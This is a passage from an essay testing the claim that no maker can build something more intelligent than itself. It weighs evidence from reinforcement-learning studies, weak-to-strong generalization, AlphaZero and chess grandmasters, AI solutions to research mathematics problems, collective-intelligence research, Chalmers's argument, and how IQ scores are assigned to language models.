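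Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on what the model knew beforehand. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning produces real gains on tasks slightly harder than those in the original training, but not on tasks that are already familiar or far too difficult. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen problems with two linked parts learned to solve problems with three to five. Models that knew the separate skills but had never seen them linked didn't improve, although the paper notes that other researchers found the opposite. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and almost never found a new kind of strategy.

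*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 70 percent of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7²⁰). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it succeeds more than one time in three. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of reach.

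It is also unclear what it means for an ability to be in the base model already. Yue and colleagues point out that a program that picks words at random would produce a correct proof if it had enough attempts. They avoid this difficulty by using realistic numbers of attempts. But a student who produces 256 different answers, one of them correct, and can't tell which one it is hasn't solved the problem. Training that makes her give the correct answer first has made her better at mathematics in the ordinary sense, even if that answer was already among the 256.

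The dispute matters more to developers than to the creator principle, because it compares a trained model with its base model rather than with people. Even if the base model limits what the trained model can do, that limit may be above the ability of any person who wrote the training text, because a base model can combine what they knew. None of these experiments shows that it is, since they used problems whose answers people already knew. The three studies by Yue, Chen and Bangera also used models with at most 32 billion settings, so the achievements of much larger models in mathematics need to be considered separately.

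If the base model sets a limit, developers have ways to raise it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) lists search, tools, problems of increasing difficulty and learning from another model. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger model.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Many answers can't be checked automatically. To make a chatbot helpful, developers usually ask people to compare its replies, then train it to produce the kind those people prefer. If the chatbot becomes more capable than the people who judge it, their mistakes might hold it back. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the human judges.

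They first trained the small model on correct answers, so that it became a mediocre teacher. The teacher then answered new questions, and a much larger model trained on these answers, errors included. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on correct answers. They measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the flawed answers had closed:

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student with correct answers − teacher).

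If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70, and the student with correct answers 80, the share is 10/20, or 50 percent. A student who merely imitated the teacher would recover nothing. The actual results varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students |
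| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers; sometimes over 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker |
| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%; almost never over 20% |

In nearly every combination, the student did better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues could often improve the result further. On the language questions, they rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. In chess, it helped to use a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one.

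The student can do this because it has already learned a lot from ordinary text. It can already recognize a friendly film review, so the teacher only needs to indicate that it should sort reviews into friendly and unfriendly ones. The teacher's errors also seem hard to copy, and larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller ones. But students that trained for longer often began to copy the errors and got worse. Burns and colleagues expect that a student given unlimited answers from the teacher would imitate it perfectly and lose its advantage.

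Later theoretical work also identifies limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the student's success depends on how accurate the teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy, and that too much training on the teacher's answers does harm. For some tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves under certain assumptions that the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

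These experiments are weaker evidence against the creator principle than they first appear. The student surpassed the small model that marked its examples, but it did not get most of its ability from that model. Burns and colleagues note that people who can do many of these tasks well wrote the student's original training text, so the experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be for a machine that surpasses people. The experiments do show that the people who rate a model's answers don't have to be as capable as the model, so their intelligence can't be used to estimate the model's, or the other way round.

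### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

If a machine has gone beyond what people know, people might be able to learn from it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that were associated with particular plans, then kept only those that were missing from an analysis of human games and that helped another program choose AlphaZero's moves. They called the remaining patterns concepts and selected chess positions as puzzles for each one.

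Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
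| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster had missed AlphaZero's plan in all of the first four puzzles for this concept, but found it in two of the four new ones.

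Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to a single puzzle, and all four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so the second set may simply have been easier. The players may also have learned to guess which moves AlphaZero would choose without understanding why. For one concept, a player found the right move before the lesson and missed it afterwards. However, the players' written comments often explained correctly what AlphaZero's moves achieved, and described some of the ideas as new or unnatural.

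None of the four had built AlphaZero, but even the researchers at Google DeepMind, the company that made it, needed a new mathematical method and some of the best players in the world to find out what it had learned about chess. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from human players partly in its priorities. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. People can adopt these priorities once they have seen them in play, but they can't calculate as fast, so some of AlphaZero's plans may remain too risky for human players even after they understand them.

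## Has anyone built something more intelligent than its makers?

People have often built machines that are better than themselves at single tasks. Nobody who worked on Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov, and nobody at Google DeepMind plays chess as well as AlphaZero. A defender of the creator principle can say that chess, as a game with fixed rules, has little to do with intelligence in general. That objection is harder to make about research mathematics, where language models made rapid progress in 2026.

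### Mathematics that experts had already done

Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, runs a set of tests called FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the hardest part as 50 research-level problems, written by professional mathematicians, that can take experts weeks to solve. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro then held the record, at 13 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 the technology news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated.

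GPT-5.4 Pro's scores give no sign that it benefited from OpenAI's access to FrontierMath solutions. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, but the model solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 faulty Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so the jump from 38 to 97.6 percent compares two slightly different tests.

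Another project, First Proof, used problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Thirty referees marked 39 answers from four AI systems without knowing who had written them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed.

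Somebody already knew the answers in both tests, so the results show that machines can do mathematics at an expert level, but not that they can do what no person has done.

### Problems that nobody had solved

If a model solves an open problem, neither its designers nor the people who wrote its training text can have supplied the answer. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting ones that were still open in August 2026, and Epoch AI made these into a test. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

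Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and that four other models solved none. Each model had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It disproved one statement in all six attempts, but 172 attempts across most of the other problems produced no solutions.

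Two out of 68 is a better score than it looks, because people had solved none of these problems. A mathematician who spent three days on each would probably score zero. The test is also harsh on machines because it requires proofs in Lean, and writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another famous conjecture of Erdős in May 2026, the proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

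Epoch AI's results page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, including any solved by people. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain why such announcements are weaker evidence than a fixed test. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies also rarely disclose what a solution cost or how much mathematicians helped. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, so solving it doesn't prove that the machine had a deep new idea. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his website to measure AI, because many of the problems that machines solved were obscure and fairly easy. He makes an exception for three well-studied problems, including the conjecture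 from May, and calls their solution a watershed.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover about 6 percent of them. The true success rate may be higher because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

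Many of these results remain unverified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Only about 42 percent of the main results come with a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

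The computer checks that a Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person must check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), but Hansen thinks the Lean version is a correct solution.

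The same difficulty arose with another prize problem, about the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists recruited by OpenAI accepted a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is one of the problem's two parts. They had compared the Lean statement with the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit denies that the result solves half of the problem, and he sees few of the new ideas the subject needs in it.

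On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Three independent checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, though Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a complete review by mathematicians.

Astra's five solutions show that a machine has proved something its makers had not, even if we trust none of these announcements. Epoch AI set the problems itself, ran the attempts without human guidance and checked the proofs with a separate program. Anyone who says that a machine can never do *anything* its makers can't do therefore has to account for mathematics as well as chess.

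### General ability

Mathematics is only one kind of mental work, and it suits machines unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. AI research, which is the work the makers of these machines do, is a better test of general ability because it requires choosing a worthwhile question, designing experiments, noticing when they have gone wrong and judging what the results mean.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents, which are language models that can use a computer and work through many steps by themselves. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went similarly.

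This is a small study. Human researchers also have many papers rejected, and an author may judge someone else's answer to her own question harshly. But OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities. If the machine were better than its makers at their own job, people would presumably not need to intervene so often.

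The evidence could soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues used older models than the one behind the 722 manuscripts. Outsiders can't test that newer model because OpenAI hasn't released it. Some mathematicians suspect that it also chose some of its own problems, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised questions. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model already does part of what critics say is missing, at least in mathematics.

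We also shouldn't infer too much from failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even very capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious to people, and argue that such errors alone don't show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. We would not call a great mathematician unintelligent because he kept getting lost on the way to work. Similarly, proving a theorem that nobody else could prove doesn't show that a system can run a laboratory, so nobody has yet shown that any machine has greater general intelligence than its makers.

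### Chollet's billions of brains

Chollet argued in 2017 that no individual could ever build a machine more intelligent than its maker. He reasons that billions of human brains have failed to do so, and that with so many trials, it would already have happened if it were possible.

His explanation is that intelligence depends on much more than a brain. It needs a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools, and each kind of intelligence suits particular problems, as an octopus's suits the problem of being an octopus. If the brain were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would achieve exceptional things. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, one of 124. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, Chollet asks how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with an IQ of 170 or higher will solve a problem a tenth as important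 as Watson's. (On the bell curve there should be only about 12,000 of them, but this hardly affects his point.)

A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, objected that the same reasoning would show that no unsolved problem can be solved. Until May 2026, every mathematician who had tried to settle Erdős's conjecture had failed, which was a good reason to think the problem was difficult but no reason to think it couldn't be solved.

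We can estimate how much a run of failures tells us. The rule of succession, which Yudkowsky discusses elsewhere in his reply to Chollet, applies when we start with no idea how likely success is. After N failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(N + 2). The chance that the next m attempts all fail as well is

(N + 1) / (N + m + 1).

If m equals N, this is almost exactly one half. So after N failed attempts, the odds are about even that somebody will succeed in the next N. For Chollet, N is in the billions, which would make success in our lifetimes unlikely. But only the people who tried should count. If 100,000 people (an invented figure) have seriously worked on AI, the rule gives an even chance that one of the next 100,000 will succeed. The rule also treats every attempt as equally promising, whereas later researchers have better computers and can read earlier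 work.

Another problem with using Chollet's evidence to support the creator principle is that no single human brain has designed even an intelligence equal to a mouse's. People working alone don't design minds at any level of intelligence, just as they don't build airliners. The billions of failures show that making a mind takes a lot of work, but not that the maker's own intelligence sets the limit.

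### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply to Chollet, asks why Chollet's argument doesn't also rule out human achievements. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer that no primate could walk on the Moon. In his view, people differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzees. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. The modest advantages of a person with an IQ of 170 are therefore weak evidence about what a machine that differed from us that much could do.

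Chollet mentions children who grew up in the wild and never developed normal human abilities. Yudkowsky accepts that human brains need human company, but explains this by evolution. Children have nearly always grown up among people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. This doesn't show that an engineer couldn't build such a brain, since people make cars even though animals never evolved wheels.

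His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go and learned as AlphaZero did. Human skill at Go is a product of civilisation, stored in records of games and passed from masters to pupils. No human genius could reinvent it alone and then beat the best professionals, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system could not surpass civilisation's knowledge of reasoning and science in the same way.

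One possible reason is that a Go program can play millions of games inside a computer, while a scientist often has to wait for a chemical to react or a patient to recover, and an AI researcher has to wait for a model to train. Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. But such delays affect how quickly a machine could surpass civilisation, and give no reason to think it never will.

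Chollet also claims that civilisation improves its own problem-solving only at a steady, linear pace. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that individuals rarely change history by intelligence alone, but thinks science speeds up because it keeps producing better tools for doing science. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which physicists now use to do physics.

In January 2025 Chollet co-founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build artificial general intelligence. This is consistent with his essay, since a laboratory is a group of people who can use everything civilisation has produced.

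### Who is the maker?

The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows how hard it can be to say who made something. OpenAI spent "millions of dollars" running about 10,000 agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of using their ideas, which it denied. The agents had also learned from centuries of published mathematics. The maker of the proof might be the model, the company, the two mathematicians or the whole profession, and it is no easier to say who made the model.

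The most natural answer to who makes a language model is the team that designs it, since nobody builds one alone. This is also the only answer from which we could learn anything about a designer's IQ. But most of the model's content came from the people who wrote its training text, few of whom meant to contribute to a machine and many of whom died before there were computers. The model also would not exist without chip factories, power stations and mathematics, which is why Chollet says the maker is civilisation as a whole.

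Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", which is what an individual mind can do, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. Human intelligence has changed little over the centuries, while techne has grown enormously. People build AI with their techne, so a principle that compares a machine only with its designers' minds leaves out most of what produced it.

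If civilisation is the maker, the principle allows machines far more intelligent than any individual. Suppose the most intelligent person scored 1 on some scale and civilisation scored 1,000. A machine that scored 500 would satisfy the principle and still far exceed any person who has ever lived. So anyone who accepts Chollet's account of the maker can't use the principle to rule out a machine with superhuman general intelligence.

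The Yang–Mills proof may show such an intermediate level at one task. It builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the machine did what a group of exceptional people could have done but no individual did. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes an even closer contest, in which three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own while rumours spread of an AI proof of one of their field's biggest problems.

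Even civilisation's combined knowledge isn't an upper limit for machines on every task, since AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything civilisation knew about Go. A defender of the principle could count AlphaGo Zero as part of civilisation, so that civilisation now plays Go as well as AlphaGo Zero does. But that makes the principle trivially true, because every new machine would become part of civilisation as soon as it existed, and no machine could ever be a counterexample.

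### Does a group have an intelligence?

All this assumes that a group can have an amount of intelligence that we can compare with an individual's. The argument for a ceiling on machines needed the stronger assumption that no group is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Psychologists' laboratory studies of small groups cast doubt on both assumptions.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this tendency the general factor, or g. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar factor in groups. The researchers had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor,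 which the researchers named c, accounted for more than 40 percent of the differences between groups. The correlation between c and the intelligence of a group's most intelligent member was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions in other people's faces, and lower if a few members did most of the talking.

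Other researchers soon disputed this. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed the data and found little support for a general factor. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reported three new studies with 312 people, in which the members' IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups and taking turns to speak made no difference. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and concluded that the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. The question is still open, and it would help if more of the supporting evidence came from people who had not proposed the idea.

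But even if c is real, it ranks groups only against other groups, as IQ ranks people against other people, so a high c doesn't show that a group is more intelligent than a person. To compare the two, a psychologist would have to give both the same tasks, and the result would depend on the tasks. Suppose five people each have a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another, and anyone who finds the answer can convince the rest. The group will solve it 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), far more often than any member would alone. Chess is different because a player has to follow a consistent plan over many moves. Yudkowsky mentions a game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves on an online forum and were led by four chess masters.

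So a group can do better than its best member at one task and worse than a single outsider at another. The largest groups in these studies had five members, and nobody can extrapolate from them to a company, let alone to civilisation. Testing the claim that civilisation must be at least as intelligent as anything it makes would require measuring civilisation's intelligence, and no one knows how to do that.

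### Can a method that reaches human level go further?

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), written before his reply to Bringsjord, Chalmers argued that people are likely to build a machine with greater general intelligence than its makers, even if nobody has yet. Thorstad lists him, along with I. J. Good and others, as a defender of the idea that self-improving machines will bring about a sharp break in human history. The following argument is more modest and concerns only the step from human level to slightly above it.

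Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent systems. He then argues:

1. If people build an AI of human level, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. If they do it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. If they extend the method, they will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

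Chalmers allows that something might prevent this, such as a war or a decision to stop. Not every method is extendible. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method to produce a superhuman child. Copying a brain in detail might not be extendible either if nobody understood how the copy worked. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and simulated evolution are extendible, because people can usually improve a program once it works.

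The third premise follows almost directly from the definition, so the argument depends mostly on the first, which is also the most doubtful. A method can improve steadily for years and then level off. Progress in language models might slow down near human level because they learn from text that people wrote. Without a reason like that, it would be a strange coincidence if a method levelled off exactly there, since human level has no special meaning for a computer.

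Results in mathematics from 2026 show that it need not stop there. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 13 to 38 to 97.6 percent, and then the models began to solve problems that no one had solved before. Developers can train a model on anything a program can check, so its teachers' knowledge no longer limits it in the same way. Where nobody can check the answer quickly, as in much of AI research, it is less clear that this method can take models beyond human level, and people still intervene often. Chalmers's first premise therefore looks much better supported for mathematics than for intelligence in general.

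Extending a method can also be expensive. Epoch AI's first run on the Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, but reaching five took more than $220,000. Spending more on the same model has diminishing returns, though a better model may do much more for the same money.

These are good reasons to doubt that the method will extend far, but none of them concerns the intelligence of the designers. Once a team has a training program that works, it can run the program for longer or on more computers without becoming more intelligent. If two teams run the same program on the same data, their computers will do the same calculations and produce equally capable models, even if the best member of one team has an IQ of 130 and the best member of the other has an IQ of 150. The calculations would also be the same whoever wrote the program, so it makes no difference if a defender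 calls that person the real maker. If the models stop improving at some level, the cause must lie in the program, the data or the computers, because nothing else differs between a run that stops early and one that goes further.

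## How are machines given IQ scores, and what have they scored?

News reports have credited language models with IQs of 136, 145 and 150. Some people get such figures by giving a model a test written for people. Others convert its results on benchmarks, the standard tests that AI researchers use to compare models, to the IQ scale. One can also count how few people can match something a model has done. In every case, the IQ score represents how rare the model's performance would be among people.

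### From a score to a rarity

An IQ of 130 is (130 − 100) / 15 = 2 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve about 2.3 percent of people score at least that high, or one in 44. The same calculation gives these figures for other scores:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score at least this high | Expected number alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 189 million |
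| 136 | 2.4 | 1 in 122 | 68 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 11 million |
| 150 | 3.33 | 1 in 2,330 | 3.6 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion | 1 |

A score of 145 is 17 times rarer than a score of 130, and 160 is 43 times rarer than 145. We should expect nobody to score above about 195, so a higher figure can't describe a rank among living people.

The table is only correct for tests with a standard deviation of 15. Mensa International, a society for people who score in the top two percent, warns in *Getting your IQ Tested* that a 132 on one test can equal a 148 on another, because some tests use a standard deviation of 16 and others use 24. Both scores are two standard deviations above average, so both correspond to 130 in the table.

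High scores are also based on very few people. A norm sample of 2,000 should include about three people above 145, and there is only a 6 percent chance that it includes anyone above 160. The test's makers therefore can't observe how many questions such people usually get right, and have to assume that the pattern from lower scores continues. Wechsler's tests stop at 160, according to a Wikipedia article copied in *About Mensa National Groups*. Ronald Hoeflin, however, estimated that his Mega Test could measure IQs above 190. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* reports that more than 150 members of high-IQ societies took it before a magazine published it. But only about one person in a billion should have an IQ of 190, so Hoeflin couldn't have checked the test against the results of people that rare.

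Every test also has a ceiling. Someone who gets every question right might have been able to answer harder ones, but the score doesn't show how much harder. When a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a Wechsler test, it reached the maximum score on two of them, according to Scientific American.

### Models take the Mensa Norway test

Most of the IQ scores in the news come from TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott that quizzes language models every day. It uses Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test of 35 visual puzzles with a 25-minute time limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one left empty, and the test-taker chooses which of six shapes completes the pattern. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for a wrong one.

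Mensa Norway says the result is an indication of ability, not a substitute for a professional test. Mensa International offers the same test on its own site "for entertainment purposes only". Mensa doesn't accept online results, though CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* said the model had passed the threshold for joining Norwegian Mensa.

Many models can't process images, so Lott described all 35 puzzles in words. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he says he wanted a clever blind person to be able to draw each puzzle from the description. Models that can process images get the original pictures. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask up to ten times and counts the most recent reply, according to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). The published score is the average of the model's last seven attempts at the test.

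In March 2024 ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which gave it an IQ of 85. The test doesn't give scores below 85, but Lott noticed that each question was worth 3 points near that score and extended the scale downwards at the same rate. Someone who guesses on all 35 questions, each with six options, gets 35 / 6 ≈ 5.8 right on average. That is about 7.2 fewer than 13, which gives a score of 85 − 3 × 7.2 ≈ 63.5. A score in the sixties on this scale therefore shows no more ability than guessing.

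The scores rose quickly. Claude 3 scored above 100 the same month. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 questions correctly, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. OpenAI's o3 scored 136 in April 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150 in early April 2026.

### Scores above the maximum

The test's highest score is 145. Seven results of 145 or lower can't average 147 or 150, so TrackingAI must have extended the scale at the top as well. It has not explained how, and CryptoSlate complained in 2025 that the conversion from answers to scores was not transparent. Perhaps Lott kept counting 3 points per question, which would make o1's 25 right answers worth 121, 33 worth 145 and a perfect result worth 151. This is a guess, but a score of 121 would fit The Deep Dive's headline, which put o1 ahead of nine out of ten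 people.

If the guess is correct, GPT-5.4 Pro solved nearly every puzzle. A person with the same result would score 145, the highest score on the test, which means "145 or more". A score of 150 is three times rarer among people than 145, but here the difference would come from fewer than two extra puzzles and a rule that nobody has checked against human results. The model could also be far better at such puzzles than 150 suggests, because the test has no harder ones.

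Small differences between models mean little even below the ceiling. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each of the 35 puzzles. Its score on a single attempt would typically vary by √(35 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8 puzzles, or about 5 IQ points. An average of seven attempts would still vary by about 2 IQ points. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* reproduces an April 2026 ranking in which Grok-4.20 Expert Mode has 145 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 141, a difference that could easily be luck.

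### The same puzzles in words and in pictures

The form of the questions matters much more. Before Lott put the puzzles into words, ChatGPT-4 had failed the picture version, although it sometimes reasoned correctly about shapes that it had misread. In April 2025 o1 Pro scored 122 in words and 86 in pictures. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a ranking from that June, had only text versions in its top ten. By April 2026 the results were mixed:

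| Model | Score in words | Score in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus would rank in the top 3 percent of people by its score on the verbal version of the test and in the bottom 12 percent by its score on the picture version, which is the one people take. The picture version can understate how well a model reasons if the model sees the shapes poorly, just as it would for a person who had lost her glasses. The verbal version can overstate it, because whoever describes a puzzle must decide which features of the shapes to mention, and noticing the right features is part of solving it.

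GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 on the puzzles described in words is probably a mistake. On Lott's scale, it corresponds to nine right answers, only about three more than guessing would produce. The same model scored 145 when the puzzles were shown as pictures. It may have failed to give its answers in the format that TrackingAI's program expected. An error this large is easy to notice, but one that lowered a score by ten points would look like an ordinary result.

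### Had the models seen the questions?

The puzzles are public, so a model's training data may include them along with discussions of the answers. AI researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model could remember an answer without working it out. Mensa has the same worry about people, and is replacing its paper tests with a computerised one that draws different questions for each candidate, partly because fixed questions can leak online.

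To check for contamination, Lott wrote new puzzles and kept them off the internet. In 2024 o1 still had a clear lead over other models on this private test. The scores from April 2025 allow a closer comparison:

| Model | Public test | Private test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, in words | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
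| o1 Pro, in pictures | 86 | 97 | −11 |

Contamination would raise the public scores, and most of them are higher than the private ones. The private test might also be harder, or Lott might convert its results to IQs more strictly. But either would lower all the models' private scores by roughly similar amounts, and the differences range from 31 points to below zero. Contamination could affect models this unevenly, since companies train on different data and a model that has read the answers in words may not recognise the pictures. Chance and the style of the questions could also affect some models more than others. The gap is therefore good evidence that we should distrust the public scores, but we can't tell from it how many of o3's 20 points came from memory.

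Private scores have risen too, which is hard to explain by memory. The best was 116 in April 2025 and 130 in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro led, according to Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026). (Money.bg also gives that model 73 on the public test, perhaps by confusing it with GPT-5.4 Pro.) By July 2026 the best private score was 136, equal to o3's public score from April 2025. Several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136, with or without pictures, and Claude 5 Fable scored 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

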